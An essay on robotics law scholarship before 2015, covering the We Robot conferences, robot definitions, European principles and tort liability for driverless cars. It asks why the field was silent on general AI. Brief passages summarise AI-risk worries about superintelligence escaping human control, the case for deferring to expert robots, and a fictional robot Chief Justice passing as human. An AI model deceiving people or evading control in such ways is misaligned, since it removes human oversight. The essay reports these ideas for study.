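# Robotics law before 2015 and its silence on general AI

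## What was robotics law before 2015, and who wrote it?

Robotics law is legal scholarship about machines that sense the world, process what they sense and act on the result. Scholars began to treat it as a separate field around 2010. Most of them were law professors in the United States and Canada, and many had already spent years writing about the Internet. They founded an annual conference, We Robot, which first met at the University of Miami in April 2012. They wrote about machines that were coming into use on roads, in hospitals and over battlefields, and asked who pays when a driverless car crashes and when killing by robot is a war crime. In September 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a small Federal Robotics Commission to advise the rest of the US government on such questions. Few of these scholars wrote about machines as intelligent as people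 or more intelligent, while a separate community of philosophers and computer scientists focused almost entirely on them.

Michael Froomkin, the Miami law professor who organised the first meeting, posted its press release in *Monthly Archives* (2012). It opens with "Robots are the next Internet", then distinguishes robots from the Internet because they touch the material world and will sometimes hurt people. Froomkin described a robot as "an iPhone with a corkscrew and a chainsaw attached". The post already contains much of what the field went on to write about: the Internet as the model, physical injury as the new problem, and a list of people who might be to blame (manufacturer, programmer, owner, even a neighbour who provoked the machine).

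### What counts as a robot

The usual definition of a robot comes from engineering, and lawyers know it as the sense-think-act test. Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) defines a robot as an object or system that senses the world, processes what it senses, and acts on the world. It must do all three at least to some degree. A laptop with a camera fails the test because it senses and processes but doesn't act on its surroundings. A remote-controlled car with a camera also fails because the person holding the controls does the thinking. A driverless car passes because its sensors detect the road, its software works out what to do, and the car steers.

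The word "act" in Calo's definition is awkward. His working assumption is that a system acts when it changes its environment directly, and that merely giving people information does not count. But he treats this as a matter of degree, and offers the borderline case of a room where a projected human figure walks about and talks to visitors. The program that runs it also has a line of credit and can order takeaway food. Calo thinks it would be rather arbitrary to deny that such a system acts on the world. By the same reasoning, a very capable program that only answered questions would probably fall outside the definition, but might fall inside it if given a bank account.

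Others defined robots differently. In an essay, Neil Richards, who had come to robots from Internet law, and the roboticist William Smart defined a robot as a "non-biological autonomous agent" with both physical and mental agency. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discussed the essay. The *Final Report Summary* of RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project, has nearly the same wording, but RoboLaw's researchers also counted autonomous software agents and people with robotic prostheses. So the boundary between robots and AI in general was never fixed. Calo's definition is the one that caught on. *Policing Police Robots*, a later article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes it as an emerging consensus.

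### From the Internet to robots

Cyberlaw, the legal scholarship on the Internet, began in the mid-1990s, when courts had to decide questions such as whether a Pennsylvania court could hear a case against a California company because people in Pennsylvania could open its website. In 1996 the judge and law professor Frank Easterbrook told a cyberlaw conference that its subject made no more sense as a field than a "law of the horse". Many lawsuits involve horses, he argued, but a lawyer learns more from studying contract and injury law in general than from collecting the horse cases. Lawrence Lessig, one of the founders of cyberlaw, replied three years later that lawyers could learn something general from the Internet. He argued that software can constrain what people do as effectively as a statute can, so lawyers who ignored it would miss a form of regulation.

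Robotics law inherited scholars from Internet law, along with the dispute over whether a technology needs its own field of law. Calo observed that many of the few important works on robots and law came from people who also studied the Internet. Two of the conference's founders fit this description. Froomkin had written in 1995 about the metaphors courts use for encryption, and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa had written in 2004 about software "bots" that coax information out of consumers. The novelist Cory Doctorow revived the "law of the horse" objection. As a University of Washington news page recounts, he argued that any legal principle he could think of for robots would be just as useful for computers.

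Calo argued that a technology deserves separate treatment when its spread into ordinary life requires systematic changes to law or legal institutions to preserve, or deliberately replace, the earlier balance of values. Railways arguably did this in the nineteenth century by speeding the spread of the negligence rule, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. Radio did it in the 1920s, when Congress set up the Federal Radio Commission. Calo argued that robots might do the same because three qualities set them apart from earlier technology. He had presented these qualities at We Robot in April 2014, in a paper then called "Robots and the New Cyberlaw". Robohub's *WeRobot2014 conference and the diffusion of robots into society* (2014) listed them as embodiment, emergence and "social meaning". The published article calls the last one "social valence".

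*Embodiment* is a robot's capacity to act physically, and so to injure people and damage property. US courts had long shielded software makers from most liability, partly through the economic loss doctrine, which generally stops people from suing in tort (the law of compensation for injuries) when they have lost only money or data. If a word processor freezes and destroys a manuscript, hardly anyone thinks of suing. But the doctrine does not cover bodily harm. A household robot may run code from many different developers, just as a personal computer does, and a bug in it can break someone's arm. Courts and legislators then face a choice they rarely faced with the Internet. They can let the injured sue, which might slow the industry down, or extend the old protection to machines that can hurt people.

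*Emergence* means useful behaviour that the makers and users of a system could not predict in detail. Calo preferred the word to "autonomy", which suggests that a machine decides or intends things, because he saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of the day did. Emergence complicates foreseeability, the legal test of whether a reasonable person could have expected the kind of harm that occurred. If a robot sent to deliver a parcel finds a surprising way to do the job and badly injures a passer-by in the process, nobody intended the injury, and perhaps nobody could have expected it. But the owner may well have bought the robot because it could find its own solutions. Calo called this a victim without a perpetrator, and he suggested that tort law might have to rely less on foreseeability and more on managing risk in advance.

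Calo used the term *social valence* for people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were living agents. He gave the example of a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot. Under tort law, someone hurt while saving another person can ordinarily often recover money from whoever created the danger, but someone hurt while saving a possession cannot. Pets count as possessions under this rule, and a New York court rejected the claim of a plaintiff who had gone onto a roof to rescue a cat. If people form deep and predictable attachments to machines, should a court treat the rescue of a robot like the rescue of a person or like the rescue of a possession?

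None of this requires a machine near human intelligence. Calo illustrates emergence with the ant colony, where simple rules add up to complicated behaviour, and people attribute social roles even to shapes moving on a page. The theory worked well for robots that were already on sale or nearly so.

### The people, and those who came before them

Lawyers had been writing about thinking machines for thirty years by then. Calo's footnotes lead back to Sam Lehman-Wilzig, who in 1981 surveyed the ways a legal system might assign responsibility for an artificial being, comparing it to a product, a dangerous animal, a slave, a child, an agent and a legal person, among others. In 1986 Pamela Samuelson asked who owns a work that a computer generates. In 1992 Lawrence Solum wrote about legal personhood for artificial intelligences, which would mean giving them rights and duties in law, as humans and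 companies have. Curtis Karnow wrote in 1996 about liability for networks of interacting programs, and collected evidence that nobody can test software completely. RoboLaw's researchers called many of these older investigations "sketchy", since robots were still closer to science fiction than to fact, and noted that much of the work concerned software agents. Their verdict deserves somewhat less weight because the same passage presents RoboLaw as the first in-depth study of its subject. Lehman-Wilzig's comparisons, at least, were still in use three decades later.

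Around 2010, the writers began to meet. net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026) credits the We Robot conference to Froomkin, Calo and Kerr, who wanted lawyers and engineers to think together about robots well before conflicts arose, though the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* page names only Froomkin as founder. Stanford hosted the second meeting in 2013, and Miami the third in 2014. Many guests came from outside law. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who was co-teaching a Harvard course called "Robot Rights", attended the first meeting, as did a retired brigadier general. *We Robot 2012 Videos Online Soon* (Froomkin, 2012) lists short films from the event with the philosopher Samir Chopra, Lisa Shay of the US Military Academy and F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina. According to Calo, the conference came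 to attract nearly as many roboticists as lawyers.

They worked on different problems. Hubbard wrote about how to divide the cost of physical injuries from sophisticated robots, and Darling wrote about whether the law should forbid cruelty to social robots. Richards and Smart worried about metaphor, and warned lawyers above all against thinking of robots as people. Many of these authors, including Karnow, appear in *Robot Law*, the collection that Calo, Froomkin and Kerr edited in 2016, twenty years after Karnow's article on interacting programs. Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen (2025) edited a second volume, which covers AI as well as robotics.

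The scholars who wrote about robotics law before 2015 were a small group, and they knew they were early. The Jotwell reviewer called the field "premature" and meant it kindly, on the view that lawyers should give advice before trouble starts. Because these scholars made a point of looking ahead, their silence on general AI is more curious than it would be in a field that dealt only with decided cases.

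### The European strand

In Britain the work began slightly earlier and was less purely legal. In September 2010 two research councils, which fund science and the humanities, brought engineers, artists, philosophers and social scientists together for a retreat on robotics. Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer, also attended and described the retreat days later in a blog post, *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, written under the name Pangloss (2010). The group started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which command robots not to harm people, and decided that the rules should instead bind the people who design, buy and use robots, because robots cannot understand a law. Edwards also raised the foreseeability problem, more than three years before Calo's conference paper, by asking whether a manufacturer is negligent if it could not have foreseen what its robot would learn to do after some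 months "in the wild".

The group published five principles online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted them with their commentary. Under the principles, robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them mainly to kill except for national security. Humans are the responsible agents. Robots are products and should be safe and secure; they should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines; and it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for one. An early draft by Edwards would have left robots some capacity to protect themselves, but the group removed that provision. The principles were partly meant to calm the public. Edwards wrote of an inherited fear of the "runaway killer robot" and of the need for reassurance, which may help explain why nobody at such meetings seemed keen to discuss machines that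 escape human control.

RoboLaw was larger and more conventional. It began in 2012 with a budget of €1.9 million, most of it from the European Commission, and released its guidelines on 22 September 2014, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), a repost from *The Economist*. RoboLaw's teams compared the law of several European countries with that of the United States, Japan and China, and studied automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots in depth. They found that none of these countries gave robots legal personality, and they doubted that robotics as a whole needed a special code; some machines might need tailored rules, while others would fit under existing law with small changes. The project's ethical work was meant to address short- and medium-term challenges. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin published a book in 2013 on robots in criminal law, contract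 and tort.

### General AI, and the other literature of 2014

General AI, which some writers call "human-level AI", is a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither has to be conscious or have a body, so a general AI could run entirely on servers.

Before 2015 the people who worried most about such systems belonged to a small network of researchers called the AI risk community, few of whom were lawyers. It centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They worried that a system much more capable than its makers might pursue goals its makers had specified badly, and that people might then be unable to stop or correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, set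 out the case at length in *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014. Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission and the RoboLaw guidelines both appeared that September.

Within a few months, one group published a book about losing control of machines, and another published plans for governing drones, cars and surgical robots. "Silence" may be too strong a word for the lawyers' treatment of general AI. Calo's article mentions human-level AI in a caveat that sets the subject aside, so that omission, at least, was deliberate and open. Other legal scholars had written about conscious or intelligent machines before him, in the older literature on personhood. Two questions remain, how complete the silence was given these exceptions and what explains the rest of it. Legal scholars may have considered general AI and judged it too far off, the way they choose their subjects may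 have led them away from it, or the two groups may not have read each other.

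## What did the We Robot conferences discuss?

The programmes of the first three We Robot conferences are probably the best record of what robotics lawyers wanted to discuss. The University of Miami School of Law issued the call for papers for the first conference in November 2011, listing eleven topics. They ranged from practical ones, such as robots that work beside people in small businesses, to stranger ones, such as who is liable when a robotic limb acts on its wearer's unconscious command. Two came fairly close to AI in general: responsibility for robots "capable of exhibiting emergent behavior", and the differences between virtual and physical robots. None mentioned machines as intelligent as people. But the organisers called the topics "only examples" and wrote that they hoped to help set a research agenda, so someone could have submitted a three-page synopsis on superintelligence.

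Robohub's *Call for papers* (2013), for the 2014 meeting, barely changed the wording from two years earlier. It describes robotics as something that "is becoming" a transformative technology, whereas the 2011 wording described it only as likely to become one. It also adds that robots have "autonomous decision-making capabilities".

### How a session worked

At We Robot, a discussant rather than the author had up to ten minutes to present and criticise each paper. The author then had five minutes to reply, and the audience, which was expected to have read the paper, discussed it for the rest of the session. The 2012 timetable gave each stand-alone paper 75 minutes, which left about an hour for the audience.

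Chopra (2012), in *We Robot 2012*, wrote that presenting Hubbard's paper on injuries from sophisticated robots as its discussant was much harder than presenting his own work. Hubbard had argued that robots with emergent behaviour would force changes in tort law. Chopra asked how the law should understand emergence, and whether a robot would have to show features of living systems, such as keeping itself stable. He also asked what the law should mean by autonomy, since some philosophers' definitions, including Kant's, would exclude some humans. The audience then argued about whether robots are more usefully compared to animals or to children.

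Discussions like this could go further than the papers did. In *We Robot Conference*, his live notes on the opening session of the first meeting, the law professor Josh Blackman (2012) reports that Calo objected to Richards and Smart's essay on how the law should think about robots because it gave no basis for leaving out autonomous agents without bodies. Chopra was annoyed by how often people that day called robots "just tools", and pointed out that nobody has proved that robots could never be sophisticated enough to be persons. But neither Chopra nor Blackman reports anyone asking what would happen if people lost control of such a machine. Nor does the journalist Wendy Grossman in Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, which covers robot butlers, sex robots and automated police. The three accounts agree, but they are short, so they are weak evidence that nobody raised the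 question.

### The papers, counted

The three conferences had 36 papers in total, not counting demonstrations, company presentations and panels without papers. We Robot's archive for 2012 lists twelve, plus one work in progress. The 2013 meeting at Stanford had nine, according to the session recordings Robohub posted. It was titled "Getting Down to Business" and concentrated on the immediate commercial prospects of robotics. The 2014 programme lists fifteen. In the table, each paper counts once under machine, once under legal field and once under harm.

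| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 12 | 9 | 15 | 36 |
| *Machine* | | | | |
| Robots or automation in general | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Home, school and social robots | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Military robots | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Policing and surveillance systems | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Civilian drones | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Driverless cars | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Machines in expert jobs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
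| *Legal field* | | | | |
| Liability and responsibility | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Policing and privacy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Law of war | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Regulation, licences and codes of ethics | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Legal theory, and the status of robots | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Equality, consent and work | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| *Main harm* | | | | |
| Injury or death | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Lost privacy, or misuse of state power | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
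| Social harm, such as unequal treatment | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Several harms, or unclear | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Many of these placings are judgement calls, because titles show less than texts do. "Human Factors in Robotic Torts" goes with the car papers despite its general title, because its discussant, Blackman (2013), talked about autonomous vehicles in *The Threat To Robo-Cars*. "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covered, goes with policing because it was an experiment in turning speed limits into code. Millar's *Proxy Prudence* is about semi-autonomous robots, but it goes with the car papers because it begins with a self-driving car that will hurt someone whichever way it swerves. Where neither the title nor a summary settles the matter, the paper goes with the rest of its panel, which is why a paper by Froomkin and Zak Colangelo on self-defence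 against robots is with the drone papers.

The programme committee also selected the papers, so the programmes reflect the organisers' interests, which differed slightly from those of the people writing papers. Calo (2014) reported that the third conference accepted only 25 per cent of submissions. It accepted fifteen papers, which implies about sixty submissions, and some of the 45 rejected papers may have been about general AI.

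Subject to those cautions, none of the 36 titles contains the words "artificial intelligence" or "superintelligence", and injury and death are the most common harm. Outside the military papers, that mostly means accidents with a few victims. At the commercial meeting in 2013, according to Robohub's *WeRobot 2013* (2013), "massive tort liability" was what would keep a robotics company's chief lawyer awake at night. A third of the papers in 2012 were about war. By 2014 war no longer appeared in the titles, and there was a panel on drones over American neighbourhoods.

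The rest of the programmes were more varied. Kristen Thomasen, then at the University of Ottawa, wrote about a proposed immigration kiosk with two screens, one showing a computer-generated interrogator while the other flashed images and measured the traveller's responses. Kris Hauser and two colleagues at Indiana University wrote about privacy and household robots that rely on the cloud, and Aaron Saiger of Fordham wrote about robots in school and pupils with disabilities. Ann Bartow of Pace Law School suggested that domestic robots might create housework instead of reducing it. A legislature could have taken up all of these problems in 2014, and none of them requires a machine with anything like human intelligence.

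### The papers closest to general AI

Three papers came closer. J. Storrs Hall, a scientist who had published *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* in 2007, was the author with the most obvious interest in general AI. Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007) reported that he spoke that September at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2012 his paper "Machine Agency: a Philosophical and Technological Roadmap" had a We Robot session to itself, with Peter Asaro, who works on robot arms control, as discussant. So at least one person had spoken to both communities.

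Hall's argument is hard to recover because the paper's text does not turn up in searches, and the We Robot page that should introduce it, *J Storrs Hall on “Machine Agency”* (2012), now contains only spam links for things like wedding make-up. The title suggests a forecast of how machines would come to count as agents. Given Hall's book, the paper may well have discussed general AI, so it may be wrong to say that the early conferences ignored the subject.

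Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, and Ian Kerr wrote the second paper for the same meeting, *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*. The surviving version, which they revised after the conference, is a chapter of the 2016 collection *Robot Law*. The paper begins with Watson, the IBM system that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. On the second page, it quotes a long passage about general AI, or something beyond it: machines that "can do all things better than human beings". In the passage, people come to depend on the machines' decisions until they have no practical choice but to accept them. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote the passage, and the computer scientist Bill Joy had made it famous in *Wired* in 2000. Millar and Kerr say that the choices they have in mind don't lead to Kaczynski's extreme outcomes, but that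 his basic logic is "neither far-off nor far-fetched".

The theme was probably there from the start. The summary of Kerr's 2012 draft, *Delegation, Relinquishment and Responsibility*, mentions Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines run the world economy and people learn they may no longer be in charge.

Millar and Kerr, writing about medicine and driving, call a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it does some well-defined set of expert tasks better, on average, than the average human expert. Such a robot will often surprise its programmers, because it works on huge and changing sets of data, and its code doesn't fully explain its success. Suppose such a robot and a doctor disagree about an emergency patient, and there is no time to compare their reasons. Before the outcome is known, the only basis for choosing between them is the robot's better record. Doctors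 are already expected to follow the best available evidence, which here favours the robot. Millar and Kerr conclude that a doctor who overrules the robot and turns out to be right was just lucky, and that as a general policy people ought to let the robot decide.

One objection is that the doctor might sometimes have clear evidence that the robot is wrong. Millar and Kerr reply that in most disagreements between experts both sides think their evidence is clear, so this doesn't help anyone choose. Their reply seems to overlook that a robot can be better on average but worse with some recognisable group of patients, and that a hospital could collect evidence of this. A rule that let doctors overrule the robot for those patients would follow the evidence better than a rule that never let them. This exception only limits Millar and Kerr's argument, because a doctor would have no grounds for overruling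 a robot that was better with every group anyone could identify.

Millar and Kerr worry about what happens legally when the robot then gets a case wrong. The robot isn't defective in the usual sense, so product liability fits badly. A court would normally ask a human doctor to explain the decision, but perhaps nobody can explain the robot's decision, including the people who built it. The hospital can only point to the record, in which the robot gets nine cases in ten right and the doctors get seven. Millar and Kerr don't want the law simply to require that robots' decisions be explainable, because this might rule out some of the most useful robots.

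All the victims in these examples are single patients, or people in a car. Millar and Kerr say that the robot run amok "is not our primary concern", and admit they have given little thought to how people might keep control after delegating decisions. But their reasoning also applies outside hospitals. If machines became better than the average expert in every profession, including government, the same appeal to the evidence would justify handing over all of that work, one task at a time. The result would look a lot like the Kaczynski passage they began with. They quote it, so they are aware of this possibility, but they discuss only the early stages.

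Froomkin, the discussant, came closest to addressing large-scale harm. The notes by Blackman (2012), in *Dr. Watson?*, record a worry about a "robot monoculture". If every hospital relied on the same system, its errors would be consistent and hard to eliminate, and Froomkin asked whether it would be negligent to let this happen. Such errors could hurt a great many people, but this would be the same sort of accident as a bad batch of vaccine, and people could still switch the machine off.

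### The robot judge

The third paper is the only one of the 36 known to have a human-level AI as its main character. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, ask what would follow if the head of the US Supreme Court turned out to be a machine. In the version they wrote for the conference website, kidnappers wound Roberts in London, and surgeons discover that his biology is only skin deep. A robotics company had built him as an experiment, got him into Harvard Law School with an embellished application, and then left him alone. He has no political programming, only an ability to learn and the ambition of a typical first-year law student. Kerr (2019), in *Chief Justice John Roberts Is a Robot*, adds that he believes he is human.

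Kerr and Mathen give three reasons to doubt that his judgments still count. First, a judge must swear an oath of office, and they think a robot programmed to believe it is human can't form the moral intention that gives an oath its meaning. Second, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, they say a judge must accept a rule as a reason for acting, not just act as it requires. Third, a judge must justify decisions to a community, and they argue that only a member of the community can do this.

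The discussant was Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, who recalled in *John Roberts* (2014) that he had "demurred" and argued for a "canon of avoidance". This was a lawyer's joke about how courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case without them. People in the audience talked a good deal about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human in conversation. A later post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, applies the same idea to judges, arguing that if a system reliably writes opinions that lawyers consider sound, they should accept it as a judge, whatever goes on inside it. Kerr disagreed, and told Axios in *Can judging be automated?* that with judging "the process is the point of the exercise". The disagreement is about what judges are for. Someone who wants correct and well-argued decisions has little reason to object to a robot judge,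 while someone who thinks that people should answer to one another for how they use power will object however good the decisions are.

Nobody in the story seems frightened, which is odd to read now. The machine has passed as a brilliant human for decades, its makers have given up any control over it, and it holds one of the most powerful offices in the United States for life. Kerr and Mathen ask whether its rulings are legitimate, whereas a researcher from the AI risk community would probably have asked first what the machine wanted and what else it might do to get it.

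Kerr co-wrote both papers, and both assume that the machine works. The expert robot is defined as making better decisions than the doctors, and the robot judge has done its job so well that nobody noticed. The papers therefore discuss whether people should hand over a decision and who is responsible for it afterwards. The AI risk community started from the opposite assumption, that the makers of a very capable machine might get its goals wrong. Without that assumption, there is no large-scale loss of control to write about, however intelligent the machine is.

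### The books, and Berlin in 2026

The two volumes of *Robot Law* are a rough check on the conference programmes, since their editors chose what was worth keeping. The first volume, published in 2016, opens with a chapter by Richards and Smart, and most of its chapters began as papers for the first two conferences. Hall's paper, the most likely exception to the conferences' silence on general AI, isn't among them.

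The conference has since expanded to cover AI, as the second volume did in 2025. The programme for Berlin in April 2026 has fifteen papers, as many as in 2014, but nine of the titles now mention AI or language models and only five mention robots (one mentions both). One paper is about how language models affect the vagueness of law, and another is about people who resist AI. A panel called "AI Safety and assurance" has three papers, on negligence in cases involving AI agents, the hidden rules that AI systems follow, and ways of auditing AI systems. The programme also includes a proposal for "risk bonds", a market mechanism for dealing with liability. Many of the same people are still involved. Calo co-wrote the negligence paper, Richards was a discussant, and Froomkin, Smart, Darling and Millar sat on the programme committee.

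No title mentions general AI or superintelligence. The closest is probably "Intention, But Hybrid: A New Test for Posthuman Agents", by the Serbian legal scholar Janko Munjić. If robotics lawyers had left out general AI only because it has no body, it should have appeared once the conference accepted papers on chatbots and synthetic voices. The papers may still discuss general AI in their text, as Millar and Kerr's did in 2012.

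## What did the scholars say about liability, driverless cars and drones?

Injury and death were the most common harms in the early We Robot papers. Legislatures had passed few laws about robots, so the scholars mainly asked how judges would apply decades-old tort rules. They broadly agreed that those rules would work when a part broke or an engineer made an identifiable mistake, but disagreed about accidents caused by behaviour a machine had learned.

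### A $200 sensor

Someone who sues for *negligence* must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. If a technician leaves a bolt loose on a factory robot and the arm falls on a worker, the court asks what a careful technician would have done.

Under *strict product liability*, which American courts have applied since the 1960s, people hurt by a defective product can claim from the company that sold it without proving that anyone was careless. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, explains that this approach took root because negligence had become harder to prove when products failed. A loose bolt in one robot is a manufacturing defect, because that robot departs from the company's own design. A company can also be liable for leaving out a warning, or for a bad design, which makes every unit equally dangerous. Marchant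 and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, expected most of the important lawsuits over driverless cars to be about design, since factories can produce software and navigation systems with few errors.

Courts in many states judge a product's design by the risk-utility test. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, set out the standard version in 1998. Under that version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts usually apply the test by comparing the cost of the safer design with the cost of the accidents it would prevent.

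A hypothetical company sells 100,000 driverless cars without a $200 sensor that detects pedestrians in the dark. Fitting the sensor to every car would have cost $20 million and prevented ten crashes, each costing $5 million in injuries and damage. Because the company could have avoided $50 million of harm for $20 million, leaving the sensor out is a design defect, however careful its engineers were. If the sensor had cost $600, fitting it would have cost $60 million, and the design would not have been defective even though the same ten crashes would have happened.

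The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies the numbers, but in a real case the injured person has to find them. Vladeck illustrated this with the case of a Mrs Arnold, who hurried in front of a car on Canal Street in New Orleans without looking. In 1957 a Louisiana court excused the driver because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a moment to react. Vladeck replaced the driver with a driverless car. If the industry's cars can avoid anyone they detect 12 feet away, and this car detected her at 15 feet and still hit her, she will probably win, because she can point to the other cars on the market as evidence that better performance was affordable.

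But suppose the industry's standard is 15 feet and the car detected her only at 12. Now she has to pay an engineer to testify that a shorter stopping distance was possible, and probably an economist to testify that it was worth the money. So under the risk-utility test, an injured person can lose because she can't afford the experts, even when it's clear how the accident happened.

Some states use a different test, which asks how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. Vladeck thought this could help or hurt Mrs Arnold, depending on how much of the publicity about accident-free cars a jury believed. Marchant and Lindor noted that the test was losing favour, particularly for technical products.

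The scholars also discussed what counts as a product. Vladeck noted that courts had generally treated computer code as a service, so buyers of bad software sued for breach of warranty. Product liability covers tangible things, so in Calo's example, an encyclopedia isn't a defective product just because it is wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous. A car with bad code is still a tangible product, so its victims can sue the manufacturer. Liability for a program that only gives advice was much less clear.

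### When nobody predicted the behaviour

In a variation on this case, the same company fits the sensor, tests its cars thoroughly, and lets them keep learning after it sells them. Over a year the cars learn to pull out close behind buses, which saves time and has never caused a crash. No engineer wrote this rule, and nobody at the company knows about it. Then one of the cars pulls out behind a bus and hits a child.

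To win in negligence, the child's family has to identify something that a careful company would have done differently. If nobody could reasonably have expected this kind of accident, the company wasn't careless in failing to prevent it. Product liability doesn't help much either. The car has no manufacturing defect, because it works as designed. To prove a design defect, the family needs a reasonable alternative design, but this time there is no missing $200 part. They could argue that the company should have stopped the cars from learning after sale, but that would also have stopped them from learning to avoid other crashes, and nobody knows how many. The family has neither of the two sums of money that the risk-utility test compares.

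Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law* recounts an example from Calo. Designers build a hybrid car that learns the most efficient way to run, and it learns to start every day with a full battery. One night the owners forget to plug it in, so the car runs its petrol engine to recharge. In a closed garage the exhaust could kill everyone asleep in the house.

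How badly the foreseeability test fails depends on how a court describes the accident, because the test usually concerns only the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Hardly anyone would expect a self-taught car to develop a habit involving buses, but any company that sells one can expect it to hit a pedestrian sooner or later. If judges describe the accident broadly, much of the problem goes away for cars. The problem would be harder to avoid with a household robot that hurts people in a way nobody associates with such robots.

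Courts also sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Vladeck's example was Toyota, which received more than 60,000 complaints that its cars had suddenly accelerated. Although engineers never agreed on a cause, Toyota settled with owners for $1.3 billion. After an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over one crash, it also moved to settle about 400 injury cases. A failure that keeps happening in the same way is good evidence of a defect, even if nobody can find the defect. The victim of a one-off accident lacks that evidence and has to show that such failures ordinarily come from defects.

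### Whether to change the rules

In "Sophisticated Robots" (*Florida Law Review*, 2014), Hubbard argued that existing law already strikes an appropriate balance between compensating people and encouraging innovation, and he rejected calls for fundamental change. This position is more conservative than the draft Chopra discussed at We Robot two years earlier, at least as Chopra understood the draft.

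Proof is the main difficulty for Hubbard's position. Blackman (2012), in *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From "Sophisticated Robots"*, noted that Chopra's problem case was an injury from robots that coordinate with one another. Suppose forty warehouse robots from several companies continually adjust their routes to one another and together crush a worker against a shelf. Each robot may have moved sensibly given what the others were doing. The worker has to show whose design was defective and that it caused the injury, and the court has to divide the blame among suppliers. Chopra thought injured people might ask legislatures for an easier burden of proof. The Toyota cases suggest Hubbard was right to expect some flexibility from courts, but those cases involved the same failure thousands of times.

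Karnow (2013), a California judge and technology writer, was more pessimistic. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, he suggested that negligence and strict liability would probably both be insufficient to make companies pay for harm done by autonomous robots, because foreseeability is central to tort liability. He defined "autonomous" strictly enough to exclude the drones of the time, armed or not, so his claim was about machines that mostly didn't exist yet. He also speculated that tort law might come to cover such robots if courts changed how they applied their tests. This could happen as people became familiar with the robots, because behaviour that is surprising in a robot's first year on sale may be foreseeable by its tenth, although that wouldn't help people hurt in the first year.

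Karnow had been working on the problem since at least 1996, when his article *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* examined the tort system's reliance on causation, which is hard to establish when many programs interact. He proposed a registry that would certify programs, charge their developers a premium based on risk, and pay for damage regardless of fault. Someone would still have to price the risk of unpredictable programs. Insurance may be easier than litigation here because an insurer can rely on averages, while a court has to explain a particular accident, but that advantage disappears if the machine is so new that no averages exist.

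Vladeck, a Georgetown professor who had recently run the consumer protection bureau at the Federal Trade Commission, thought courts could solve the problem themselves. He was happy to leave most accidents to ordinary product liability. His proposal was for the rest, though he admitted there might not be any. In his main example, Mrs Arnold again runs out in front of a car, this one programmed to avoid hitting people at all costs, even if it has to steer into a brick wall. Instead, the car brakes gently, protects its passengers and hits her. Nothing has broken, and a jury might even think the car made a sensible choice.

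Vladeck proposed strict liability for cases like this, with no reference to fault. Courts traditionally impose strict liability on dangerous activities such as blasting, but he couldn't use danger as the justification because he expected driverless cars to be safer than the cars they replaced. He argued instead that people hurt through no fault of their own deserve compensation, and that companies can spread the cost over everyone who buys a car. He also expected the rule to save everyone legal fees, and thought its predictability would be better for innovation than a long search for someone to blame.

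Deciding who should pay was harder. Under existing law, the car's manufacturer would normally be liable, and could recover money from the supplier of the sensors or the code only by showing that those were defective. Vladeck suggested adapting the "common enterprise" doctrine, which the Federal Trade Commission used against groups of related companies engaged in fraud. Every company that helped to build the car would be jointly liable, even if none had done anything wrong. He compared this to the fund that Congress created in 1986 for children injured by vaccines, which is financed by a tax on vaccine sales. Alternatively, the law could make the car itself a legal person and require it to carry insurance, perhaps with a switch that disables the car if the policy lapses.

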